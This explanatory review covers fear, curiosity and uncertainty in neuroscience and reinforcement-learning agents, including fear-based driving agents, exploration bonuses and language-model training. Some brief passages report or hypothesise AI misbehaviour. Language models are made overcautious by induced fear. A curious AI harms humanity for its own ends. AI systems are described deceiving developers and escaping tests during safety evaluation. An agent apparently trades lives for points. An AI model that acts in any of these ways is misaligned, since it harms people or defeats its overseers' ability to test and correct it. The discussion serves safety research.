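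Two features of the simulations favor the method. The researchers tuned $\kappa$ and $\alpha_\Omega$ separately for each environment, so they claim only that good settings exist. The agent also learned its withdrawal actions beforehand, by training in the same environment with only the punishments present. This training stands in for evolution, but an engineer would need another source for that knowledge. Because $\Omega$ and $V_p$ both start at zero, fear does not restrain the agent until it has received an unexpected punishment. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a future version could start with aversive values like those in the tail of the mouse striatum.

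They then looked for the flexible reflex in 28 people. In virtual reality, participants faced a series of jellyfish and had to either touch each one or pull back. One colour was safer to touch and another was safer to avoid. For these, the right choice prevented a painful shock 80% of the time, and the wrong choice usually brought one. For two other colours, the shock came half the time whatever the person did, until halfway through the experiment, when the choice began to matter.

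Participants received 89 shocks on average in 240 trials, compared with 120 for someone choosing at random. Someone who knew every right answer from the start would have received 66 on average, so participants avoided a little over half of the avoidable shocks. The experiment offered no reward, so it couldn't measure how much reward people lose by being cautious.

Evidence for the reflex itself is weaker. Direct measures of withdrawal bias, in choices and reaction times, gave no statistically significant result. The support comes from comparing models, as a model with a flexible weight fitted the data better than one with a fixed weight. The largest improvement in fit came from a constant bias that in most participants favoured touching the jellyfish. Uncertainty only fell during the session, so a reflex that faded with practice might look much the same. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge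 that a stricter test would also make some jellyfish less predictable over time.

### Fear in artificial agents

Engineers had built a kind of fear into machines much earlier. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a failure of deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to learn the value of actions. Once such an agent avoids disasters, they disappear from its recent training data, so the network gradually forgets them and the agent repeats them.

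Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F$ that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations and keeps the dangerous examples permanently. The agent then learns towards a lower target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In a game where a player earns more by standing higher on a hill but dies by stepping off the top, the standard agent kept dying periodically, while all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On the Atari game Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised scores and reduced the number of lives lost. On Seaquest, the score rose but the agent died about as often as it did without intrinsic fear, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

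When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a fear model that gave only five steps' warning often failed because the pole was already bound to fall by then. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the warning to 20 steps. They also proved that the fear penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is a negligible 0.005 when $\lambda = 0.5$. When $\lambda = 40$, the value in the hill game, the limit is 0.4, a large possible loss when rewards are at most 1.

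The best-known application is to driving. *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent modelled on the amygdala, with an internal model for anticipating hazards and an adversary. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the main agent maximises reward while keeping its accumulated fear below a limit, the adversary maximises that fear, and the car's action combines the outputs of both.

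TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, the project's code, contains five simulated traffic tasks, four at junctions without signals and one a longer drive through mixed traffic. He and colleagues report that their agent outperformed the other learning agents they tested and did about as well as 30 certified human drivers. Their university, NTU (2024), says the agent had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations. It also beat the human drivers at avoiding a crash when a vehicle suddenly cut in. Collisions and traffic violations measure safety directly, so these results are more relevant than a resemblance to animal behaviour, though simulated traffic leaves out much of what makes real roads dangerous.

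Several groups have since extended the idea. Rong and colleagues object that He's agent bases fear only on the current situation, so two scenes that look alike produce the same fear even if a nearby car is about to turn in one of them. Their agent predicts how the scene will develop. It follows a long-term driving policy when fear is mild and switches to an emergency policy when fear is strong. They report more completed drives and faster recovery from collisions. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats fear as a soft limit on average danger, with a penalty large enough that any route ending in a violation scores below any safe one.

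Outside driving, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) extends the Pavlovian approach to agents that use radio signals as cues. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes tests on a TurtleBot, a small physical robot on wheels, which learned separate policies for reward and punishment. Learning to avoid "pain" early on helped the robot reach its goals in mazes later.

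### Whether the biology matters

The value of neuroscience here depends on whether knowledge of brains led to a better design than engineers would have reached anyway. The biological label itself doesn't affect how well these methods work, since renaming the fear signal "predicted danger" would leave the code unchanged.

Neuroscience apparently did not guide the design of intrinsic fear. Lipton and colleagues cite no research on fear in animals, and their method combines a learned danger predictor with a penalty. The papers on driving agents refer to the amygdala more often, but loosely. Rong and colleagues name two of their signals after noradrenaline and serotonin and say the amygdala releases them, but in real brains both chemicals come mainly from the brainstem. Usai's *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* describes a robot controller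 whose "amygdala" is soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Two engineers have published driving methods both with the label and without it. Dong Hu and Chao Huang worked on *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, which combines fear with curiosity. They also worked on Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), which calls its signal "potential risk":

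$$f(s,a) = \beta\,\hat{c}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost of an action, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta$ balances them. NTU describes the fear in He's agent in nearly the same terms, as anticipated harm plus uncertainty. Hu and colleagues report that this version, without the label, outperformed both human drivers and the leading methods they compared it with. This shows that a method can perform well without being described in terms of the amygdala, but it isn't a controlled test of the label, because the method also predicts how other drivers will react.

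Mahajan's algorithm is a better example of borrowing from brains, since it takes three specific features from them: a separate memory for punishment, built-in withdrawal actions, and a weight that falls as uncertainty falls. But some of these features have engineering counterparts. Lipton's permanent store of dangerous situations also preserves the memory of harm, and Mahajan and Seymour point to an earlier method by Gehring and Precup that steers exploration using a similar average of prediction errors. Mahajan and colleagues say that an ordinary learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, and they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

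### When avoidance prevents learning

An artificial agent that avoids something can't learn that it is safe, just as a mouse can't once it stops approaching a new object. In Mahajan's algorithm, $V_p$ for a place falls only if the agent goes there and nothing hurts it. The flexible weight only partly solves this problem, because $Q$ also includes past pain, and the agent must visit the place to correct that too.

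Bad luck alone can make someone avoid a risk worth taking. Suppose a breed of dog bites once in 50 meetings, and stroking one is worthwhile at that rate but not at one in ten. Among 100 people who each meet up to ten of these dogs, about 18 will get bitten. Each of them has then seen a bite rate of at least one in ten. Someone who goes by experience alone will stop approaching the dogs and so never learn that this estimate is too high. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2015) develops this into an account of anxiety disorders, in which even a learner with the best possible strategy can end up permanently overcautious.

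*Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* describes an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. The avoidance weakened over 324 trials but was still strong at the end, although the feared outcome never came.

Pessimism about one's own future actions can spread fear further. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of anxiety by Zorowitz and colleagues in which the value of a situation mixes the best and worst available actions:

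$$V(s) = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a) + \beta\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the degree of pessimism. Suppose a path leads to a cliff, where falling has a value of −10 and turning back has a value of 0. Someone with $\beta = 0$ expects to turn back in time, so every point on the path has a value of 0. Someone with $\beta = 0.5$ comes to fear even places where nothing can hurt them yet, because the last point before the edge has a value of −5, the point before it −2.5 and the one before that −1.25.

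Mahajan and colleagues suggest that in anxiety and chronic pain, the brain may fail to turn down the withdrawal reflex once the world becomes predictable. For example, a patient who avoids moving after an injury never learns that movement no longer hurts. They predict that helping patients recognise what they can control should work better than only trying to weaken the reflex.

Language models can become overcautious too. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear cut gambling almost to zero across the range of bets tested, while adjusting the model's internal representations produced a more gradual, human-like shift. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that inducing fear in a model that handles images and text changes how much evidence it needs before it calls something dangerous. Requiring less evidence catches more real hazards but also raises more false alarms. A system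 that avoids everything it flags gets no chance to learn which alarms were false.

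## Curiosity and the search for novelty

In Shen and Dayan's model, a bonus for exploring draws even a wary mouse towards an unfamiliar object. Most people would call this curiosity, a word that covers several kinds of behaviour that researchers can distinguish in experiments. An animal may seek novelty by going where it has seldom been, seek information by going where it expects to learn something, or sometimes choose at random and find new things only by chance.

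Novelty and information often coincide, but not always. *Novelty is not surprise* explains that a novelty-seeker heads for a rarely visited place even when it knows exactly how to get there. Conversely, a gambler may still be unsure of the odds on a familiar slot machine, and so can learn from playing it even though it isn't new.

### Two ways to use uncertainty

The best-known formula for seeking information is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The learner adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. In a simple version, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits:

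$$\text{score}(k) = Q(k) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(k)}}$$

Here $Q(k)$ is the estimated value of option $k$, $n(k)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Psychologists call this directed exploration because the bonus steers the learner toward particular options.

The main alternative is Thompson sampling. For each option, the learner draws a random value from its range of beliefs about that option, then takes the option with the highest draw. The range is wider for options it knows little about, so their draws vary more and are sometimes the highest.

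Suppose a diner has eaten 25 times at an old restaurant, with an average enjoyment of 0.6, and four times at a new one, with an average of 0.5. With $c = 0.5$, the old restaurant scores $0.6 + 0.10 = 0.70$ and the new one scores $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, so UCB picks the new one. If both averages stay the same, three more visits lower the new restaurant's score to 0.69, and the diner returns to the old one. After seven meals there, the old restaurant's bonus has shrunk enough that the diner tries the new one again.

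Now let the diner use Thompson sampling, with beliefs that follow bell curves whose standard deviations equal those bonuses. The chance of choosing the new restaurant is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5 - 0.6}{\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.25^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.37) \approx 0.36$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. This diner usually goes to the old restaurant but often strays. After 25 visits to each, the chance of straying falls to 24%, and after 100 visits to each it is 8%.

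The UCB diner responds to the difference in uncertainty between the two options and may favour the one that looks worse, while the Thompson diner responds to their combined uncertainty and always favours the one that looks better. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* notes that Thompson sampling does not always favour the best-looking option when there are more than two, so it is a pure case of random exploration only in simple experiments.

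### Directed and random exploration in people

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, built a gambling task around this contrast. Players choose between two options, each labelled safe or risky. A safe option gives the same number of points throughout a round, while a risky one gives points that vary around a fixed average.

*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong, Gershman et al., 2020) describes a study in which 31 people played this game in a brain scanner. When one option was risky and the other safe, players leaned towards the risky one even at equal expected value, as UCB predicts. Thompson sampling predicts more erratic choices when both options are risky than when both are safe. The players' choices shifted that way, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

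A model that combined both strategies gave clearer support:

$$P(\text{choose 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,\text{RU} + w_3\,\frac{V}{\text{TU}}\right)$$

$V$ is the difference in estimated value, RU (relative uncertainty) is the difference in uncertainty, and TU (total uncertainty) is the combined uncertainty. With $w_3 = 0$ this is pure UCB, and with $w_2 = 0$ it is pure Thompson sampling. All three weights were reliably above zero, and simulated players who used both strategies earned more than those who used only one. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that people also use shortcuts that require less computation.

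In the scans, activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front tip of the brain, rose with relative uncertainty and predicted directed exploration from one choice to the next. Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose with total uncertainty and predicted random exploration. However, the relative-uncertainty signal was not significant in a whole-brain search after statistical correction. It was significant only when Tomov and colleagues tested a spot that an earlier study had identified, so the result is a fair replication but is limited to that spot.

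Interfering with the frontopolar cortex, the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex, gives mixed results. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, used magnetic pulses to inhibit the area on the right side, which reduced directed exploration but did not change random exploration. *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex* describes a later experiment that used a weak electric current and a different task. Inhibition was expected to increase exploration, but there was no significant change. The two kinds of exploration are fairly well separated in people's behaviour, but where each occurs in the brain is less certain.

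### Novelty as a reward

Dopamine neurons often fire at something new that has never led to a reward. The standard prediction error doesn't explain this, since an animal that expects nothing and gets nothing should have an error of zero. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain treats novelty as a reward in its own right. In the notation of temporal-difference learning, the error becomes

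$$\delta = r + b(s) + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

where $b(s)$ is a bonus that shrinks as the situation $s$ becomes familiar. Because the bonus enters the error, it also enters the animal's expectations, and the animal learns to go to places that lead to new things.

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports a test of this idea. People repeatedly chose one of four pictures, each with its own fixed chance of winning £1. They had seen some of the pictures beforehand, and others were new. Activity in the right ventral striatum followed both the ordinary prediction error and the extra error that a novelty bonus would add. But this kind of brain imaging doesn't measure dopamine itself.

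In mouse recordings by Menegas and colleagues, however, the early response to a new cue was in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine reinforces avoidance. So a burst of dopamine at something new may act as a bonus or as a warning, depending on which brain region receives it.

Another pathway for novelty seeking runs through the zona incerta, a thin region beneath the thalamus. In mice, according to *Seeking motivation and reward*, signals pass from the medial prefrontal cortex to the zona incerta, then to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area. Activating either link increased thorough investigation and silencing it reduced it, while more superficial investigation stayed the same. In monkeys, Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues (2022) found zona incerta neurons that fired when a glance at a familiar object was about to make a new one appear. Inactivating the region made the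 monkeys seek novelty less. Many of the dopamine neurons usually linked to reward did not seem to regulate this behaviour.

That suggests a drive for novelty partly separate from the ordinary reward system, which would make it easier to copy or leave out. But the zona incerta also has other functions. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes how it helps mice hunt and how a hunger hormone activates some of its cells, and suggests that the region may drive investigation in general.

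### The noisy TV

Engineers add the same kind of bonus to artificial agents, mostly for tasks where reward is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must complete a long series of correct moves before scoring, so an agent that learns only from points may never start learning. Counting visits works in a small maze but not with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly. Brains face a similar difficulty. Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019) propose in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* that the visual system represents novelty in a way that carries over from one situation to another, because its purpose is to guide learning and not just to detect new objects.

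Two methods from the late 2010s became standard. In the curiosity module that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the agent predicts what it will observe next and gets a reward equal to its error. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network $f$ with random weights that never change. A second network $\hat f$ learns to copy its output, and the bonus is the copying error:

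$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The second network learns to copy well on the kinds of images it has seen often but copies badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a measure of novelty.

Suppose the agent's maze contains a television showing random static. No one can predict the next frame, so an agent that earns reward for prediction errors can stand in front of the screen forever. Random network distillation can have the same problem, even though its first network always gives the same output for the same image. Every frame of static is an image the agent has never seen, so the second network keeps failing to match the first network's output.

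*Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a test in a 3D maze where the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. Random network distillation gave the agent its largest bonuses for watching. Adding a memory of past surprises, which reduced the bonus for familiar kinds of surprise, improved performance by about 25%, but watching still earned the largest bonuses. An agent with no bonus ignores the television because watching it brings no reward.

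### Novelty that people chase

Researchers long assumed that people don't fall into this trap. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 57 people who clicked through a network of images. A short path led to a prize. One image on the path had a side exit into a set of 50 others. At each of these, two of the three buttons led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path. The 50 images served as the television, except that participants controlled when the picture changed.

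The participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each participant could in practice reach only one, because the chance of getting a different one at the end of the path was about one in 100 million. Those whose prize was worth 2 francs had a reason to keep looking for a larger one. They searched as long in the fifth round as in the second, and spent much of that time among the random images. Some of those who had found the 4-franc prize also kept returning to these images, although there was no larger prize to find.

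Poor memory doesn't seem to be the reason, because 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path afterwards. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared learning models that differed only in what made a place attractive. The model with a bonus for rarely visited images fitted best, ahead of those with a bonus for information, a bonus for surprise, or no bonus. The difference matters because a bonus for information runs out once the learner has worked out that the images are random. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) treats novelty and surprise as points on one mathematical scale, so the difference between those two bonuses may be partly a matter of definition.

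The 2-franc group provides weaker evidence of irrational curiosity than the 4-franc group, because the experimenters had told the 2-franc group that better prizes existed. Modirshanechi and colleagues also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps, which they interpreted as inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so the exclusions may have removed some of the strongest novelty-seekers. The researchers regard their winning model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of behaviour rather than a theory of how people think.

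Either way, copying human curiosity would not obviously cure the noisy TV problem.

### Exploration bonuses in language models

Developers are again using exploration bonuses, this time to train language models. They improve a model's reasoning by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the model must find a long chain of good steps by chance before it can learn from them. Agents faced the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

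*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen methods for encouraging exploration, including UCB-style bonuses and random network distillation. They differ mostly in how they measure novelty in text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that the space of possible answers is too large for counting to work well, and that older curiosity methods need extra networks, which are awkward at this scale. It bases the bonus on the model's internal representations instead. *ExTra* (2026) describes a simpler measure, the distance between numerical summaries of the texts.

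The noisy-TV problem also arises here. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus given too freely leads to aimless exploration. For example, when the task is mathematics without outside tools, any computer code the model writes is irrelevant, however unusual, so the method excludes code from the bonus.

In *CDE* (2025), the model earns a bonus $B$ for answers that it finds surprising itself, with a cap tied to the task reward $r$:

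$$\text{bonus} = \min\left(\alpha B,\ \frac{|r|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ sets the cap. If a correct answer earns 1 and $\kappa = 3$, the bonus for surprise is at most 1/3. If a wrong answer earns 0, it gets no bonus, however surprising it is.

Such a cap keeps curiosity secondary to the task. It doesn't improve the task reward, and these methods aim at stronger reasoning, so they count as capability gains. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) mentions that researchers have also applied exploration to personalisation and safety training, which relate more directly to what people want.

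### Is a curious machine safer?

A system that never explores can't find out where the dangers are or what its users prefer, so some drive to learn seems useful for safety. But the standard exploration bonus makes an option attractive because it is unknown, even if it could do harm. The fear signal in Hu and colleagues' driving agent instead treats uncertainty as a component of risk. An option with an estimated value of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.25 is worth 0.75 to an agent that adds the uncertainty and 0.25 to one that subtracts it.

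People seem to approach uncertainty at some times and avoid it at others. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, propose that this is because mental capacity is limited, so people usually approach uncertainty but avoid it when overall uncertainty is highest. A similar rule might suit an artificial agent, though it would protect the agent from overload and not necessarily from harm.

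*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Elon Musk's argument that an AI that wants to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". Musk prefers this to programming in a morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. Alexander is fond of the idea but argues against the plan, and it does look weak. Scientists find mice interesting, and sometimes destroy parts of the animals' brains to learn more. An AI that is curious about people would have a reason to keep some of us around, but not to treat us well.

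By contrast, Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026) that an innate curiosity drive is dangerous, though it may be necessary for building a powerful brain-like AI. The AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. In his example, an AI fascinated by π wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of its digits.

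How far this worry applies depends on the kind of curiosity. A bonus for novelty would never run out, since there is always another digit, but a bonus for better predictions should run out once the AI knows how to calculate the digits and finds no further pattern in them. The second bonus could still be dangerous if the AI turned to studying people, because there is a great deal to learn about them, and some of it can be learned by doing terrible things to them.

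Byrnes's remedy is to switch off the curiosity drive once the AI understands the world. A learner that knows nothing needs an innate drive to seek information because it can't yet see that information is useful. Once it understands the world, it will seek information to achieve its other goals, much as a person reads a boring book to pass an exam. Byrnes expects that switching curiosity off would eventually make the AI more capable, because it would waste less effort.

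In an online discussion, one critic replied that an AI without curiosity would fail to notice changes, such as a fire hose it had overlooked during a rescue. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no built-in drive to protect its queen in chess but learns to do so because losing the queen usually loses the game. Similarly, he argued, a capable AI that really wanted to rescue someone would look for the fire hose because it would help with the rescue. They disagree over whether experience can replace built-in curiosity, and Byrnes's answer seems right for a sufficiently capable planner.

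The argument also fits today's language models less closely than the AI Byrnes has in mind. Language models don't start reinforcement learning from scratch, because they have already trained on a vast amount of text, and developers give the bonus for novelty only during training. A model could still keep seeking novelty after the bonus ends.

The hard part with a brain-like AI is choosing when to switch off its curiosity. Byrnes expects that developers may have to find the right moment by trial and error, but has no good answer for how to do this safely when the systems might be trying to deceive them and escape from the tests.

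## How brains register what they do not know

Curiosity and caution both depend on an estimate of how much the agent doesn't know. Without one, the agent explores the wrong places and avoids the wrong things. The estimate is hard to make because a prediction can fail through chance or because the world has changed, and the agent should respond differently to each.

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty using the daily decision whether to take an umbrella. Someone who watches the weather forecast regularly knows that it is sometimes wrong, and this known unreliability is expected uncertainty. If the forecast suddenly becomes much less reliable, perhaps because El Niño has begun, the viewer faces unexpected uncertainty and may do better to look at the clouds. A single wrong forecast fits either case, so the viewer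 can err by abandoning a good forecast after a chance miss or by continuing to trust one that has become unreliable. Distribution shift should produce unexpected uncertainty in an AI system, if the system can register the shift.

### Acetylcholine and noradrenaline

Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). Both are neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of neurons release over wide areas of the brain, where they change how other neurons respond and learn. The cortex gets its noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of cells in the brainstem.

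Two older experiments suggested this division. In one, a cue showed where a target would probably appear, and subjects responded faster when the cue was correct. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, reduced this advantage, while scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, increased it. That makes sense if acetylcholine signals how unreliable the cue is. In the other, rats learned a route through a maze from spatial cues, and then the experimenters switched to visual cues without warning. Rats with extra noradrenaline noticed the switch sooner.

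Yu and Dayan designed a task to show how the two signals might work together. Five arrows of different colours each point left or right, and then a light comes on at one side. One colour predicts the side fairly reliably and the rest are irrelevant, but the experimenter can change the predictive colour at any time. Acetylcholine represents $A$, the estimated probability that the arrow of the trusted colour is wrong on any one trial. Noradrenaline represents $N$, the estimated probability that the trusted colour is no longer the predictive one.

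Now suppose the trusted arrow points the wrong way. If its colour is still predictive, the chance of this was $A$. If not, the chance was 0.5, since an irrelevant arrow is wrong half the time. A change is therefore the likelier explanation when $0.5N > A(1-N)$, which rearranges to the rule in the model:

$$N > \frac{A}{0.5 + A}$$

When an arrow is wrong 1% of the time, a learner should conclude from one miss that the colour has changed if it thought the probability of a change was above 2% before the miss. When the arrow is wrong 30% of the time, that probability would have to be above 37.5%.

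Yu and Dayan then halved each signal in simulation. With too little noradrenaline, the learner kept following the old colour long after it had stopped working. With too little acetylcholine, it mistook ordinary misses for changes and kept switching. Halving both did less damage than halving either one, because a low $A$ lowers the threshold that a weak $N$ has to reach.

### What later experiments found

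Since Yu and Dayan built their theory around existing results, later experiments were the stronger test. In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016) gave 128 volunteers a placebo or a drug that blocked receptors for noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine. The volunteers pressed a button to match each of 1,200 symbols. A hidden rule, which changed every 50 trials, made some symbols likely to follow others.

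Marshall and colleagues concluded that noradrenaline affects learning about unexpected changes, as the theory predicts. They gave acetylcholine a slightly different role from the theory's, concluding that it affects the balance between attributing a surprise to chance and attributing it to a change. Dopamine seemed to help people turn their estimates into fast responses. The conclusion about noradrenaline came from fitting a learning model to each person's reaction times, but in two comparisons of the reaction times themselves, the difference from placebo came mainly from the group given the acetylcholine blocker.

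Animal experiments also link noradrenaline to how animals respond to change. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, rats kept returning to old reward locations when researchers silenced the locus coeruleus neurons that project to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. In *Distinct catecholaminergic pathways projecting to hippocampal CA1 transmit contrasting signals during navigation*, when mice in virtual reality suddenly entered an unfamiliar corridor, activity rose in the axons reaching the hippocampus from the locus coeruleus, but not in those from a dopamine area. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025) suppressed the locus coeruleus with a drug and found that animals learned less well from rewards that fell short of expectations. The effect depended on the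 task, however. When two rewarded cues stopped producing any reward, the drug did not change how quickly the animals stopped responding.

*How uncertain are you?* measured locus coeruleus activity in people indirectly, through pupil size, which partly follows it. Unexpected uncertainty produced sustained pupil dilation. Noise made real changes harder to detect. According to the study, this suggests that the two systems are not independent. Yu and Dayan's rule predicts this, because the threshold for $N$ rises with $A$.

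Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a brain-imaging study that linked unexpected uncertainty to lower activity in what may have been the locus coeruleus, a region so small that scanners have trouble identifying it. *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty* (Tu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) connects acetylcholine to learning about uncertain threats in mice, so its role extends beyond cues about where to look.

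*Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious difficulty. Yu and Dayan thought noradrenaline suited a global alarm partly because the neurons that release it seemed to act alike. Su and colleagues traced 132 of these neurons in mice and found that most projected mainly to one part of the nervous system. They also recorded from 241 such neurons while mice chose between two water spouts whose chances of reward kept changing. Neurons projecting to the cortex fired when a mouse switched spouts, but they also responded to reward prediction errors, which occur even in a stable world whenever a spout that usually gives a reward doesn't. So noradrenaline does help animals adapt to change, but the idea that each kind of uncertainty has its own chemical is probably too simple.

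### How fast to learn

Knowing why a prediction failed is useful because it tells the learner how much to change its mind. Suppose a commuter expects a journey to take 30 minutes and today it takes 40. The best adjustment, under standard assumptions, is the error of 10 minutes multiplied by the gain:

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The prior variance measures how unsure the commuter is about the typical journey time, and the noise variance measures how much journeys vary from day to day. $K$ plays the same role as the learning rate $\alpha$ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it changes with circumstances.

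With a noise variance of 4 and a prior variance of 1, the gain is 0.2, and the commuter now expects 32 minutes. Signs that the timetable has changed might raise the prior variance to 16. The gain is then 0.8, and the commuter expects 38 minutes instead. Each further journey reduces the uncertainty, so if nothing else changes, the gain falls to 0.44, then 0.31, then 0.24.

More noise lowers the gain. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 16, the gain is only 0.06, because one slow journey is weak evidence about the next. Learning should therefore speed up with ignorance and slow down with randomness. Yu and Dayan let acetylcholine represent both, though they acknowledge that the two play different roles in theory.

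People do adjust their learning in roughly this way. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose between two options whose chances of reward either stayed the same for a long time or reversed every 30 or 40 trials. People learned faster when the chances kept reversing, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed the estimated rate of change. *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty* adds evidence that noradrenaline plays a part. A 40 mg dose of propranolol, which blocks some of noradrenaline's effects, made people slower to update their beliefs and, under high uncertainty, more reliant on what they already expected.

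### A network that adjusts its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built an artificial version of adjustable learning based on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state, rather than on neuromodulators. Their network classified handwritten digits while the experimenters kept swapping labels, so that, for example, every image of a zero then counted as a nine.

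After every 100 images, the network could also "ingest" the digit it had just seen, which would change its learning rate. A digit it classified as 5 or more would raise the rate by a fixed step, and a lower one would reduce it. Before deciding, the network simulated training on its 100 most recent images at the old and new rates, and it ingested the digit only if the new rate gave better accuracy.

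With no swaps, the self-regulating network was slightly less accurate than one with a fixed learning rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When swaps became rare again, however, its learning rate stayed high, which may have reduced its accuracy.

Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network's vulnerability, meaning that its mistakes can damage its ability to learn. But the digit decides only whether the network tests a higher or a lower rate, and the benefit comes from the test on recent images. An engineer could drop the digits and test both directions. The fixed rate was also the other network's starting value, so a higher fixed rate might have coped with the swaps too. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with Adam, a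 standard algorithm that adjusts the size of each learning step. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work with regulation on several timescales.

### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons

The dopamine system seems to carry some of the brain's information about uncertainty. The standard learning rule stores only the average reward for each situation, so an animal that learned this way couldn't tell a reliable drop of juice from an equal chance of two drops or none.

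Distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this uses many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases}\alpha_i^{+}\,(r - V_i) & \text{if } r > V_i\\ \alpha_i^{-}\,(r - V_i) & \text{if } r < V_i\end{cases}$$

Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. A predictor that weights good and bad surprises equally settles around 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles around 7.5, and one that does the reverse settles around 2.5. If the cue always led to a reward of 5, all three would settle at 5. The spread between their predictions therefore shows how variable the reward is.

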